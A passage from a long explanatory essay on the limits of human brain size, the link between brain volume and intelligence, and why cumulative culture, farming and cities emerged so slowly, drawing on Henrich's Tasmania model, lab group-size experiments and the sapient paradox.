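Hofman argues that the brain would reach its maximum processing capacity at about 3,500 cm³, two to three times its present size. In his model, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of the brain as it enlarges. The rest of the brain also grows at first, to a peak of 366 cm³, but then shrinks until a brain of 8,750 cm³ has no room for it. Hofman thinks that a brain enlarged past the point where this peak occurs would become worse at combining information, even though it had more neurons.

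Other calculations give a somewhat lower limit. The cortex folds to fit into the skull, but more folding makes the folds narrower, with less room for fibres to enter and leave. In one model of this constraint, the best brain size is 2,800 cm³. Peter Cochrane and colleagues modelled the balance between connections and signal speed, and concluded that the best brain would have about twice the present volume. They estimated that the human brain is 20 to 30% below the maximum processing capacity.

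These estimates are long extrapolations. No living primate has a larger brain than humans, so nobody can check how a primate brain of 3,500 cm³ would work. The estimates also assume the basic design would stay the same. Hofman's estimate is the hardest to accept, since it isn't obvious that intelligence should peak at the brain size where the parts outside the cortex do.

By all the estimates, human brains stopped growing well short of the limit, so wiring can't explain why they stopped where they did, but it might explain why further growth would have achieved less and less. If Cochrane's figures are right, doubling the brain's size would raise its processing capacity by only 25 to 43%, and any further growth would lower it, so a loop that relied on adding brain tissue would stop raising capacity after one doubling.

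### Counting neurons

The number of neurons may matter more to intelligence than brain volume. In most mammals, larger brains have larger neurons, so a rodent brain with twice the mass has only about 60% more neurons. Suzana Herculano-Houzel found that most primate neurons stay small as brains get larger. An owl monkey's brain has about twice the mass of a marmoset's and about twice as many neurons. According to Fox, a rodent with as many neurons as a human would need a brain weighing 45 kilograms, while a human brain weighs 1.4 kilograms.

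A larger human brain would therefore probably have gained neurons almost in proportion to its size. It is harder to say how much intelligence those neurons would have added. In 2005, Gerhard Roth and Ursula Dicke reviewed possible predictors of intelligence across species and thought the best were the number of neurons in the cortex and the speed at which they communicate.

Elephants fit this idea well. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel and colleagues, 2014) reports that an African elephant's brain has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human's. Nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which coordinates movement. Only 5.6 billion are in the cortex, compared with about 16 billion in a human's. Long-finned pilot whales fit the idea less well. Mortensen and colleagues (2014) estimated that they have about 37 billion neurons in the neocortex, the main part of the cortex,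 which is roughly twice the human number. Pilot whales may be more intelligent than tests can easily show, but they have shown no sign of outthinking humans. Slower communication between their neurons might be part of the reason.

### Brain size and test scores

Comparing people with one another avoids some of these problems because all human brains have much the same design. The first study to compare MRI scans with test scores found a correlation of 0.51 in 40 college students. Nave, Jung and colleagues (2018) point out that estimates then fell as samples grew. *Genome-wide meta-analysis of brain volume identifies genomic loci and genes* attributes part of the fall to publication bias, since strong correlations are reported more often than weak ones. The last column of the table gives the square of the correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores associated with differences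 in brain volume.

| People scanned | Correlation | Share of differences in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 40 students | 0.51 | 26% |
| More than 8,000 people in 148 samples | 0.24 | 6% |
| 13,608 British adults, one reasoning test | 0.19 | 4% |
| 18,426 British adults, up to four tests | 0.28 | 8% |

The figure of 0.24 comes from *Meta-analysis of associations between human brain volume and intelligence differences* (Pietschnig, Penke and colleagues, 2015), which warns against using brain size as a stand-in for intelligence. The 0.19 comes from *Are Bigger Brains Smarter?*, by Nave and colleagues, who registered their plan in advance and took account of height and social background, among other things. Their test was short and not very reliable, which tends to weaken a correlation, and the four-test analysis of people from the same British project gave a higher figure. Better tests may raise it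 further. *Genetic variation, brain, and intelligence differences*, a review, cites an estimate of 0.39 from the studies of healthy adults with the best testing. It also reports that men have substantially larger brains than women on average but that their average scores differ very little or not at all, so other features of the brain must be able to make up for size.

A correlation might also arise because well-nourished children from prosperous families grow larger brains and learn more at school. Comparing siblings removes much of this effect, since they usually grow up in the same home. *Brain size does not predict general cognitive ability within families* (Schoenemann, Budinger and colleagues) compared 36 pairs of sisters and found no link, but a study that small could easily miss a weak one. *The causal influence of brain size on human intelligence* (Lee, McGue and colleagues, 2019)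 studied 1,022 people and found a correlation of 0.18 within families, after correcting for measurement error. In another 2,698 people, it found a correlation of 0.19 for head circumference.

Genetic evidence also suggests that size has some effect. If larger brains make people more intelligent, genetic variants that enlarge the brain should usually raise test scores. Variants that raise test scores need not enlarge the brain, because they could work in other ways. Lee and Morris (2025) describe results that fit this pattern. All 24 variants most strongly linked to brain volume affected intelligence in the same direction, but only 151 of the 243 variants most strongly linked to intelligence affected brain volume in the same direction. The pattern has weakened as larger studies have added more variants. Lee and Morris suspect that volume may be a proxy for something else, such as the number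 of neurons in certain regions.

The within-family correlation gives a rough estimate of how much a larger brain might have raised intelligence. If the whole correlation of 0.18 is causal, an extra standard deviation of brain volume, or about 10%, adds 0.18 standard deviations of intelligence, which is 2.7 IQ points. A brain 50% larger would then add about 13 or 14 points. This extrapolates well beyond the normal range of brain sizes, and wiring problems would probably make the true gain smaller. Even the full gain would put an average person above only about four-fifths of the population, and people who score far higher have not amplified their own intelligence.

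Neanderthal brains, at about 1,500 cm³, were perhaps 15% larger than the present human average. By the same calculation, that would add about four IQ points, far too little to detect from stone tools. The extra volume may have added nothing, since Neanderthals also had heavier bodies. Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar (2013) argued from the size of Neanderthal eye sockets that more of the brain dealt with vision, leaving less for other purposes. We therefore know from Neanderthal skulls that a larger brain was possible, but not whether the extra volume increased intelligence.

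### What growing brains imply about returns

Yudkowsky thinks that brain size accounts for little of the difference between humans and chimpanzees, and that most of it comes from better "algorithms", meaning ways of processing information. He argues that selection can change the size of an organ quickly, so if enlarging an *Australopithecus* brain had been enough to produce a human one, the human brain would probably have evolved much sooner. Data from living people support him. Among them, each standard deviation of brain size goes with 2.7 IQ points, and at that rate the growth of hominin brains by about 13 standard deviations in three million years would account for only 35 points.

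Yudkowsky then uses the growth of hominin brains as evidence about the returns on larger brains. Suppose a mutation lets a brain do the same thinking with 19% of the body's energy instead of 20%. If more thinking would bring little benefit, selection should shrink the brain to save energy, much as someone whose room is already well lit will spend less on lighting after buying more efficient bulbs. But hominin brains grew. Yudkowsky compares this to the Jevons paradox in economics, in which people use more of a resource when it can be used more efficiently. He concludes that larger brains must have produced significantly more thinking, and that this must have led to significantly more surviving offspring.

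The conclusion depends on what made brains grow. Let *B* be the size of the brain, *e* the amount of thinking each unit of brain does, *a* the value of thinking for reproduction, and *c* the cost of each unit of brain. Suppose that returns diminish so much that each doubling of thinking adds only the same fixed benefit. The net benefit of a brain is then

*a* ln(*eB*) − *cB*

and it is greatest when *B* = *a*/*c*. Efficiency has dropped out, so better algorithms would leave the size of the brain unchanged. If returns diminish more slowly than this, better algorithms make brains grow, and if they diminish faster, brains shrink. Yudkowsky is therefore right that if efficiency was all that changed, returns can't have diminished very sharply.

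But *a* and *c* probably changed as well. Meat and cooking made a large brain easier to feed, and teaching, rivalry or a harder environment may have made intelligence more valuable. If *c* halved and *a* doubled, the best brain size would quadruple, even if each doubling of thinking still added no more benefit than the one before. That is a larger increase than the one from a chimpanzee's brain to a human's. Brains could therefore have grown as they did under the logarithmic returns that Yudkowsky associates with an "intelligence fizzle", in which self-improvement soon dies out.

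A more modest part of his argument still holds. Human brains are only three to four times the size of *Australopithecus* brains, so a very large gain in ability did not require a hundredfold increase in tissue. This counts against the view, held by some people, that each further step in intelligence needs exponentially more computing power.

Yudkowsky also distinguishes the cognitive return, which is the intelligence gained from more brain, from the fitness return, which is the number of extra descendants gained from more intelligence. His example is John von Neumann, who was reputedly one of the most intelligent people ever and had one child. Yudkowsky infers from Neanderthals, and from living people with unusually large heads, that selection has not strongly favoured larger brains in recent times. Brain growth depends on both returns, so it would have stopped even if larger brains were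 much more intelligent, as long as their owners raised no more children. The end of that growth is therefore weak evidence about whether a larger brain would have been more intelligent.

### Did evolution leave easy improvements?

Anyone who proposes a better brain has to explain why people don't already have it. Nick Bostrom and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, called this the "evolutionary optimality challenge" in *The Wisdom of Nature* (2009). They thought a proposed improvement deserves suspicion unless there is a good answer to the challenge, and they described three kinds of good answer.

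One is that the trade-offs have changed. Concentrating on written symbols for hours would have been little use to a hunter-gatherer, but it is valuable now. Another is that people value traits that selection doesn't favor. In twentieth-century Iceland, people with more of the genetic variants associated with education had fewer children, so selection worked against variants that many parents would be glad for their children to have. The last is that evolution may be unable to make the improvement. Electrical signals travel millions of times faster in a copper wire than in an axon, but no animal has evolved metal nerves.

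A moderately larger brain could plausibly be beneficial now even though evolution did not produce one, because plentiful food and safe surgery have changed the trade-offs. This implies that for most of prehistory, the disadvantages would often have outweighed the benefits.

Whether a better-designed brain of the same size would be more intelligent depends on how close the present design is to the best possible one. Laughlin's work on noise suggests that the thinnest axons can hardly get thinner. Honeybees, octopuses, crows and intelligent mammals have very different-looking brains, but their circuits for tasks such as vision and navigation have the same basic arrangement, which Roth sees as another sign of a mature design. *Constancy and trade-offs in the neuroanatomical and metabolic design* adds that many features of the cortex are nearly the same in the smallest mammals and the largest.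 These features may be optimal in some sense, but neuroscientists don't know whether they optimise delay, wiring, volume or some mixture. Karbowski (2017), in *Models of brain design*, questions whether such regularities reflect what works best or simply the laws of physics.

The brain uses far more energy than the most basic physical limit on computing requires. At body temperature, erasing one bit of information must release at least 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. If the brain performs 10¹⁵ elementary operations a second on 20 watts, each operation uses nearly seven million times that much. The comparison is a little unfair, because an operation in the brain may involve many bits, and the minimum doesn't include the energy needed to send signals from place to place, which is about four-fifths of the energy used in the human cortex. Evolution had only living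 cells to work with, so the brain could be close to the best that cells can do and still be far from the best that physics allows. An engineer who could use other materials would not face the same limits.

Even among brains made of cells, the average human brain is evidently not the best possible. As far as anyone knows, von Neumann's brain was not close to twice the normal size, so most of his advantage must have come from how it worked. Natural selection had trouble building on brains like his because reproduction breaks up rare combinations of genes.

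## Why was knowledge so slow to accumulate?

For most of the past 300,000 years, tools changed so slowly that few people can have noticed any progress in their lifetimes. This is surprising because knowledge should accumulate much faster than genetic improvements. Exceptional people can't pass on their whole minds to their children, but they can teach others what they discover. A hunter who invents a better spear can show it to anyone, and they can start improving it the same week.

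### Knowledge kept in heads

Before writing, nearly everything people knew was in living brains, and they could pass it on only by talking and demonstrating. Speech is slow. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared people reading the same texts aloud in 17 languages and found that they conveyed about 39 bits of information per second on average. Speakers of some languages produce more syllables per second, but each syllable carries less information. At 39 bits per second, an hour of talk conveys about 18 kilobytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion connections between neurons. If each held a single bit, reading them all out would take about 80,000 years of non-stop talking.

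Many practical skills are hard to put into words, although a few words can be very useful to a listener who already knows a lot. Shaping flint into tools takes years to learn, according to *The neural underpinnings of repeated skill transfer in human cultural evolution*. The paper describes an experiment in which people passed simple flint-working skills along a chain. They did better when each person taught the next, especially through speech, than when learners had to work backwards from finished tools.

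Teaching seems to matter most for difficult skills. In *Human Teaching and Cumulative Cultural Evolution*, Caldwell, Renner and Atkinson (2017) asked people to tie knots, some after studying finished knots and others with help from an experienced partner. The partner's help improved performance only on the most complex knots. Similarly, *The foundations of the human cultural niche* describes a computer game in which players could easily reproduce an item if they saw which resources went into it, but had to guess the rest if they saw only part of the recipe.

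Knowledge could also be lost when the people who held it died. In the 1820s, an epidemic killed many of the older Polar Inuit, an isolated group in north-west Greenland. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich report in *The cultural niche* (2011) that the survivors could no longer make kayaks, bows and arrows or fishing spears. They went without them for about 40 years, until Inuit from the Baffin Island area arrived and taught them again. Many of the survivors must have remembered what a kayak looked like, and they certainly had a use for one, but they didn't know how to build it.

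### A model of imperfect copying

A group can lose skills even without a disaster, because most learners end up a little worse than their teachers. *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004) models this. Suppose *N* people make fishing nets, some better than others, and every learner tries to copy the best net-maker. Most learners miss something and do worse than her, but a few do better through luck or experiment. In the model, the copying loss, *α*, is how far the most common result falls short of the best net-maker's skill, and the spread, *β*, is how widely learners' results vary.

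Two effects determine how average skill changes from one generation to the next. Learners gain from copying the best person instead of an average one. Henrich assumes that skill follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long upper tail. In this distribution, the best of *N* people is about *β* ln *N* above the average. Learners then lose some of that advantage through imperfect copying. Their most common result is *α* below the best net-maker, but the long upper tail makes their average result slightly better than that, by 0.577*β*. The average change in skill, Δ*z*, is the gain minus the loss:

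Δ*z* = *β* ln *N* − (*α* − 0.577*β*) = −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)

Population size matters because the best of many people is likely to be better than the best of a few, just as the fastest runner in a city is usually faster than the fastest in a village. Variation also helps, because the more learners' results vary, the better the luckiest learner will do.

Skill stops falling when Δ*z* is zero, which happens at a population of

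*N*\* = *e*^(*α*/*β* − 0.577)

A population needs about 620 learners to maintain a skill with an *α*/*β* of 7, and about 4,550 to maintain one with an *α*/*β* of 9. The table shows what happens to both skills when a population shrinks from 5,000 learners to 800.

| Skill | Change per generation with 5,000 learners | Change per generation with 800 learners |
|---|---|---|
| Easier (*α*/*β* = 7) | +2.09*β* | +0.26*β* |
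| Harder (*α*/*β* = 9) | +0.09*β* | −1.74*β* |

The smaller population keeps improving the easier skill, more slowly, but loses the harder one. Someone may occasionally reinvent a good net, but the next generation will copy it imperfectly, and with so few learners, the improvement will probably disappear before it leaves any trace for archaeologists.

The equation also helps explain why knowledge didn't grow rapidly in large groups. If *N*, *α* and *β* stay the same, every generation adds the same amount of skill, so progress doesn't accelerate. Doubling the number of learners raises the gain per generation by only 0.69*β*. More elaborate skills are also harder to copy, so *α* tends to rise as skill improves, until the gain falls to zero. For skill growth to amplify itself, better skills would have to make copying more reliable or support a larger population.

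Learning also takes longer as knowledge grows. *Variable cultural acquisition costs constrain cumulative cultural evolution* (Mesoudi, 2011) models a society in which more complex knowledge takes more effort to learn. In the model, each generation eventually spends so much effort learning what its predecessors knew that it has none left for innovation, and progress stops. People can raise the limit on knowledge only by finding easier ways to learn or invent.

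### What happened in Tasmania?

Henrich developed his model to explain the tools of the Aboriginal Tasmanians. Their ancestors walked from mainland Australia about 34,000 years ago. Rising seas flooded the land bridge between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, cutting the islanders off from the mainland for about 10,000 years. There were perhaps 4,000 of them when Europeans arrived. Henrich estimates that a typical skill had about 800 learners, leaving out children and older people and assuming that men and women learned different skills.

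European observers recorded only about 24 kinds of tool in Tasmania. Aboriginal people across the strait had almost all of these and hundreds more, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and several sorts of net. Tasmanians were making bone tools at least 18,000 years ago, but these later became rarer and cruder. At Rocky Cape, there was one bone tool for every three stone tools 7,000 years ago, but only one for every 15 by 4,000 years ago. Soon afterwards, bone tools disappeared altogether. Fish bones vanished from Tasmanian sites about 3,800 years ago, and Europeans reported that the islanders were disgusted by the idea of eating fish. Meanwhile, stone tools became somewhat finer. This pattern fits the model, which predicts that simple skills improve and harder ones disappear after a fall in population.

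Henrich's model assumes that people everywhere have the same mental abilities. On his account, any population as small and isolated as the islanders would have lost the same skills. His explanation therefore doesn't require the mental decline that the archaeologist Rhys Jones suggested when he described the islanders' history as a "slow strangulation of the mind".

Other archaeologists have suggested that Tasmanians gave up fishing and warm clothing because seals and greased skin suited the climate better. Henrich replies that people in similar or colder places made different choices. The Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, 10 degrees further south, wore sewn capes and moccasins, fished with nets and barbed spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven tools. The Fuegians were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and exchanged ideas with people to the north. The Tiwi,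 about 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland. In a comparison of 23 foraging groups, their tools for getting food tied with the Tasmanians' as the simplest, even though the Tiwi lived in the tropics.

*Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) objects that bone points are the only artefacts Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. To make one, a person only had to break a long bone and rub the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes, waterproof shelters and shell necklaces, all of which were harder to make. They also kept up a rich tradition of songs, dances and stories. If a shortage of learners had caused the losses, bone points should have been among the last things they lost.

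This objection weakens the case considerably. Wear on the tips of the points suggests that they may have been awls for sewing fitted clothes, in which case the difficult skill that disappeared was tailoring. That is plausible but hard to confirm, because clothes rarely survive. Fishing is also uncertain evidence, because the fish bones may have come from the stomachs of seals that people butchered. Henrich says that his argument doesn't depend on fishing, and that it would be just as puzzling if Tasmanians had never taken it up. But that changes the claim, because a tool that people on the mainland had and Tasmanians lacked is evidence of loss only if someone once made it in Tasmania.

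The evidence of lost skills is clearer elsewhere. The people of the Torres Islands, in Vanuatu, must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by the early twentieth century they had only bamboo rafts, which were too flimsy for fishing. People on the neighbouring Banks Islands also lost the ability to make canoes, but had begun to recover it by the mid-nineteenth century. Henrich admits that the evidence isn't detailed enough to show whether a shortage of learners caused these losses.

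### Groups in the laboratory

In an experiment published in 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues divided 366 male students into groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16 to play a computer game. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, each student watched a video about how to make an arrowhead or a fishing net and then tried to draw one. Nets were harder to draw than arrowheads but potentially worth more. Players could learn from others in their group between rounds. Science News' *Bigger numbers, not better brains, smarten human cultures* reports that larger groups developed more effective designs.

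Larger groups were also less likely to give up on nets entirely. Andersson and Read (2014) reanalysed the results in *Group size and cultural complexity* and claimed that larger groups had done worse. Derex (2014) estimated in *Derex et al. reply* that a single player had an 80% chance of drawing an arrowhead in the last round, and so a 20% chance of drawing a net. The last column below shows how many groups would have had no net-makers if every player had that 20% chance, whatever the size of the group.

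| Players per group | Number of groups | Groups with no net-makers in the last round | Number expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | 8 | 9.6 |
| 4 | 12 | 5 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 16 | 12 | 1 | 0.3 |

The expected numbers are very close to the real ones. Even if group size had no effect on individual ability, a group of 16 would have a 97% chance of containing at least one net-maker, compared with 36% for a pair. Individuals in larger groups made nets more often, but the difference was not statistically significant. Derex replies that this sampling effect is the main way population size is supposed to work. That is fair, since a skill can spread again if one person in the group still has it. But the result is better evidence that large groups keep difficult skills than that they make people better at them.

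In *Sociality influences cultural complexity*, Muthukrishna, Shulman and colleagues (2014) varied the number of people each learner could copy. *The emergence of collective knowledge and cumulative culture* explains that some learners had one model from the previous "generation" and others had five. In one task, beginners had to recreate an image with editing software. Over ten generations, performance improved steadily with five models but did not improve with one. In the other task, experts taught the first generation to tie complicated knots. Skill then declined in both conditions, but faster with only one model. By the last generation of both tasks, everyone with five models outperformed everyone with one. The knot task is the closest laboratory parallel to Tasmania, because the participants started with a difficult skill and gradually lost it.

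Kempe and Mesoudi, in *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation*, also found a benefit from larger groups when 80 people worked on jigsaw puzzles. But population size doesn't help with every task. It didn't affect how much complexity folk tales kept as people retold them, and people who saw more examples of paper planes didn't make planes that flew further. Having more examples to copy may help mainly when learners can tell which one is best and combine what they see.

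More contact isn't always better. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups* (2016), Derex and Boyd had groups of players develop a remedy for an imaginary virus. The best remedies combined the products of two separate lines of discovery. When all the players could see one another's results, they tended to commit early to whichever line looked better. Partly connected groups explored more possibilities and produced more complex remedies. People need some contact to combine their ideas, but if they always copy the same success, they may have few different ideas to combine.

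The link between population and progress is not simple. Ice Age people lived in small bands that met from time to time, which might have helped them produce new ideas. But a band's ideas could be lost if it died out before sharing them.

### Toolkits in the real world

Laboratory groups are tiny and their generations last minutes, so their results need checking against real societies. Kline and Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, counted the kinds of tool that ten island societies used to get food from the sea. Societies with more people tended to have more kinds of tool and more complicated ones. Malekula, with about 1,100 people, had 13 kinds, and Hawaii, with about 275,000, had 71. Hawaii therefore had about 250 times as many people as Malekula but only about five times as many kinds of tool.

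Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation. Only two, Kline and Boyd's study and a study of 45 small-scale food-producing societies, supported a link between population size and technological complexity. In four of the other six, only environmental risk, such as the danger of a failed food supply, predicted complex technology. Specialization could instead explain the two positive results. Larger societies have more specialists, and a full-time carpenter can master more difficult techniques than someone who also has to fish and farm.

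*Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, a reply by Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, argues that several of the negative studies measured the wrong population. A census counts the members of one group, but *N* is the number of people who learn from one another, and foragers often learn from neighbouring groups. A band of 50 people with many contacts might draw on the knowledge of thousands. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test. Anyone can blame a negative result on contacts that nobody measured, so a fairer test would measure them first.

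Vaesen and colleagues also dispute the assumption that everyone copies the most skilled person. People in small societies often say that they learned mainly from their parents. If children copy only their parents, population size has no effect in the model, and it also has none if everyone copies the most common way of doing something. Henrich had already considered a mixture in which learners copy the best person a proportion *p* of the time and their parents otherwise. The change in skill is then

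Δ*z* = *p*[−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*)]

A small *p* slows both progress and loss, but the population needed to maintain the skill stays the same unless *p* is zero.

Henrich and colleagues point out that people often learn first from their parents and later from anyone who is clearly better. Aka foragers in Central Africa reported learning most skills from a parent, but young men also learned from great elephant hunters. The Aka could hardly have adopted the crossbow by learning only from parents who had never used one. Among Khanty foragers in Siberia, sons learn basic ski designs from their fathers and then borrow or invent improvements.

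The model's assumption that the copying loss is fixed is less convincing. Vaesen and colleagues note that people can make up for a lack of gifted teachers by practising more. They also consider a community that used to net 100 fish a day but can now catch only 90. It might switch to hand lines, which the model needs for simpler tools to replace complex ones, but it might also keep its nets and accept the smaller catch, eat more of something else, or trade. Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016) later explained in *Reply to Henrich et al* that they had not rejected population size as an influence on culture, only its use to explain the archaeological record.

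The two sides therefore disagree less than their tone suggests. Experiments show that having more people to learn from can preserve difficult skills and sometimes improve them, but it is much less certain that this effect explains any particular change in prehistory. Ice Age populations were certainly sparse, partly because of the climate, so the conditions for losing skills were common even if Tasmania turns out to be a poor example.

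### When did knowledge begin to build up?

Biologists call culture "cumulative" when people build on what they have learned until they can do things that none of them could have invented alone. Many animals learn from one another without going this far. The date when human ancestors developed cumulative culture shows how much time the cultural loop had to work.

Early stone tools alone don't show when knowledge began to accumulate, because a person may be able to discover how to make them without learning from others. *The co-evolution of hominins and Stone Age culture* estimates from the ages of known sites that hominins first made flaked tools about 3.9 million years ago. The best-known early type, the Oldowan, probably began between 3.4 and 3.1 million years ago. In *Early knapping techniques do not necessitate cultural transmission* (2022), Snyder, Reeves and Tennie gave people who knew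 nothing about stone-working a task that required a sharp edge, and the participants worked out the basic early techniques for themselves. Modern adults have much larger brains than the first toolmakers and have all used knives, so the experiment doesn't prove that early hominins could do the same.

Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity suggests that cumulative culture began during the Middle Pleistocene*, looked for the time when tools became too complicated for one person to invent. They counted the separate procedures used to make each kind of tool. From the tools of other primates and experiments with stone-working, they estimated that tools made without cumulative culture could involve at most about six procedures.

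| Years ago | Procedures needed to make a stone tool |
|---|---|
| 3.3 million to 1.8 million | 1 to 6 |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 | 4 to 7 |
| After 600,000 | 5 to 18 |

They concluded that hominins depended on cumulative culture by about 600,000 years ago, roughly 300,000 years before the earliest known *Homo sapiens*. Other researchers have reached similar dates by studying particular technologies. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture* places the first evidence between about 750,000 and 125,000 years ago, when people began making especially difficult stone tools and fixing stone points to wooden shafts. Gluing and binding the points is very hard to learn just by watching. *Late Acheulian stone-working by the riverbank* interprets handaxes from Jaljulia, in Israel, as evidence of cumulative culture, because their makers prepared the stone so that they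 could strike off a flake of a chosen shape.

The date of 600,000 years ago is best treated as the latest date. Wood, hide and fibre usually rot, so hominins might have been building on each other's knowledge of traps or bags long before this appeared in their stone tools. Knowledge about where to find food in a drought leaves no trace at all. The limit of six procedures is also an estimate, and a slightly higher or lower limit would change the date.

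A more general objection is that complexity may be the wrong measure of progress. *Complexity and technological evolution* questions whether researchers have ever shown that technology becomes more complex over time. Two studies often cited as evidence counted important scientific discoveries and traced how inventions grew out of earlier ones, but neither measured complexity. Paige and Perreault do measure it, by counting the steps in making a tool, but more steps don't always make a better tool. Vaesen and colleagues point out that Inuit hunters attached floats to their harpoons to tire a diving seal, but that beyond a certain number, more floats would only have made the harpoon harder to use. If people found a simpler way to make an equally good blade, Paige and Perreault's method would count that progress as decline.

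Early toolmaking, at least, seems to have been hard to lose. *A continuous record of early human stone tool production* (Key, Williams and colleagues, 2025) found no gap in the dates of Oldowan sites across Africa long enough to suggest that hominins ever forgot how to make stone tools. This fits Henrich's model, in which even a few learners can maintain an easy skill. But if hominins could easily rediscover the techniques, they might have lost and reinvented them many times without leaving a long gap. In either case, the continuity of simple tools does not show what happened to difficult ones.

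If Paige and Perreault's date is right, the cultural loop had been running for about 24,000 generations. For most of that time, it was still producing stone tools that took no more than 18 procedures to make. An early start therefore makes the slow progress more puzzling.

### Accumulation without a limit

Humans may not be the only species with cumulative culture. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (2024), Morgan and Feldman argue that other animals also inherit gains that build up over generations, sometimes by means other than learning. When a young leafcutter ant queen leaves to start a colony, she takes some of her mother's fungus as a food crop. The ants have passed down these crops for millions of years, and the fungus is now very different from its wild relatives. Crowded locusts pass on chemical changes that affect how their genes work and make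 their offspring better suited to life in swarms. These changes build up for several generations and then stop accumulating.

According to Morgan and Feldman, faithful copying isn't unique to humans either. They think human culture differs in the range of things it can contain. Ants can pass on better fungus, but they can't use the same system to pass on a better nest or a new way of defending it. People can add a new tool, rule or story to almost anything they already know. Morgan and Feldman suggest that this depends on an ability to plan long sequences of actions with goals inside other goals. To make an arrow, for example, someone has to straighten the shaft, which requires a fire, which requires dry wood.

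The claim is hard to test because researchers can only observe that a process hasn't run out of possibilities yet, and a very distant limit would look the same as none. Animal cultures may also seem more limited than they are because people have studied few of them for long. The distinction is still useful because it separates how far human knowledge could eventually go from how fast it grew.

If Morgan and Feldman are right, then once people had this ability, their slow progress wasn't a sign that they were nearing the limit of what culture could contain. Someone living 100,000 years ago could have learned to write or smelt copper from a teacher. But no such teacher existed, and in a small band, anyone who took the first step towards either skill might have died before someone else learned it.

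## Why did farming and cities come so long after modern brains?

People began farming about 11,500 years ago, and some of their descendants in Mesopotamia were living in cities by about 5,500 years ago. By then, human brains had been roughly their modern size for nearly 300,000 years. The archaeologist Colin Renfrew calls this delay the "sapient paradox". In *Archaeological Evidence for Mind* (2013), he asks why the "tectonic phase" of human development is only 10,000 years old if the genetic basis of humankind existed 200,000 years ago. The tectonic phase is his term for the period of villages, towns and cities that began with farming. He acknowledges earlier signs of mind, such as shell beads and engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa, but considers them meagre.

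The length of the delay depends on what counts as modern. In the table, the delay ends 11,600 years ago, when the last glacial period ended and the Holocene, the present warm period, began.

| What became modern | Years ago | Delay in years | Generations of 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain size | 300,000 | 288,000 | 11,500 |
| The genetic basis, by Renfrew's date | 200,000 | 188,000 | 7,500 |
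| Brain structure, on one reading of the skulls | 160,000 | 148,000 | 5,900 |
| Brain shape, on another reading | 100,000 to 35,000 | 88,000 to 23,000 | 3,500 to 900 |
| Behaviour, if it changed suddenly | 50,000 to 40,000 | 38,000 to 28,000 | 1,500 to 1,100 |

Even if the brain improved at the latest of these dates, people went on hunting and gathering for more than 20,000 years afterward. A late improvement could therefore explain only part of the delay.

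### Were early brains like ours?

The people of Jebel Irhoud had brains of about 1,400 cm³, but their braincases were long and low, not round like ours. Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz scanned 20 fossil skulls of *Homo sapiens* for *The evolution of modern human brain shape* (2018) and found that brain shape changed gradually, reaching its present range between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. The cerebellum and the parietal areas, towards the top and back of the brain, came to bulge outwards. The Max Planck Society's *Modern human brain organization emerged only recently* (2018) says parietal areas help with planning, working memory, number and tool use, among other things. In living people, the round shape develops within a few months around birth, an important time for the brain's wiring. Neubauer and colleagues therefore suspect that genes for early brain development were still changing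 while behaviour became modern, which would mean that slow biological change caused part of the delay.

According to Archaeology's *New Thoughts on Human Brain Evolution* (2018), four of the skulls in their sample are 120,000 to 115,000 years old, and the next oldest is 36,000 years old. The sample therefore has no skulls from the nearly 80,000 years in which the change supposedly finished. A skull from Border Cave in South Africa, which is between 82,000 and 170,000 years old, already held a nearly round brain.

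In *Endocranial ontogeny and evolution in early Homo sapiens* (2022), Zollikofer, Bienvenu and colleagues doubt that the change in shape came from the brain. The brain almost stops growing at five or six, but the face and the base of the skull keep growing until adulthood and can alter the shape of the braincase. If early brains were built differently, the difference should already be visible in children. They compared living people with fossils from Herto in Ethiopia, about 160,000 years old, and from two later sites in Israel. The fossil children's braincases did not differ significantly from those of living children, but the fossil adults' braincases did differ from those of living adults. Early people also had larger faces. The team concluded that brains had a modern structure by 160,000 years ago and that faces shrank afterwards.

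The comparison of children relied on only three fossil children, whose braincases lay at the edge of the range of living people, so it could easily have missed a modest difference. The adults from Herto and from Qafzeh in Israel also remained outside that range after the researchers adjusted for face size. Neither team could see how the neurons connected, because a braincase preserves only the shape of the brain's outer surface. The skulls are consistent with a late change in the brain, but they don't show that one happened.

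### A sudden mutation

The archaeologist Richard Klein proposed a much faster biological change, a mutation that reorganised the brain 50,000 to 40,000 years ago without enlarging it and perhaps made modern spoken language possible. MIT OpenCourseWare's *The pace of elaboration of early human culture* (2006) excerpts his argument that before then, tools were remarkably uniform across long periods and distances, burials were simple, and nobody left unequivocal art.

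Stanford Magazine's *Suddenly Smarter* (2002) describes his comparison of people who camped in the same South African caves at different times. People who lived there between about 120,000 and 60,000 years ago hunted eland, a docile antelope, but mostly avoided buffalo and did not fish. People who arrived about 20,000 years ago hunted dangerous animals, fished and made art.

To spread through a population of 10,000 people in 10,000 years, a mutation would have had to give its carriers about 5% more children. That is a strong but plausible advantage, since some estimates for the variant that lets adults digest milk are at least as high.

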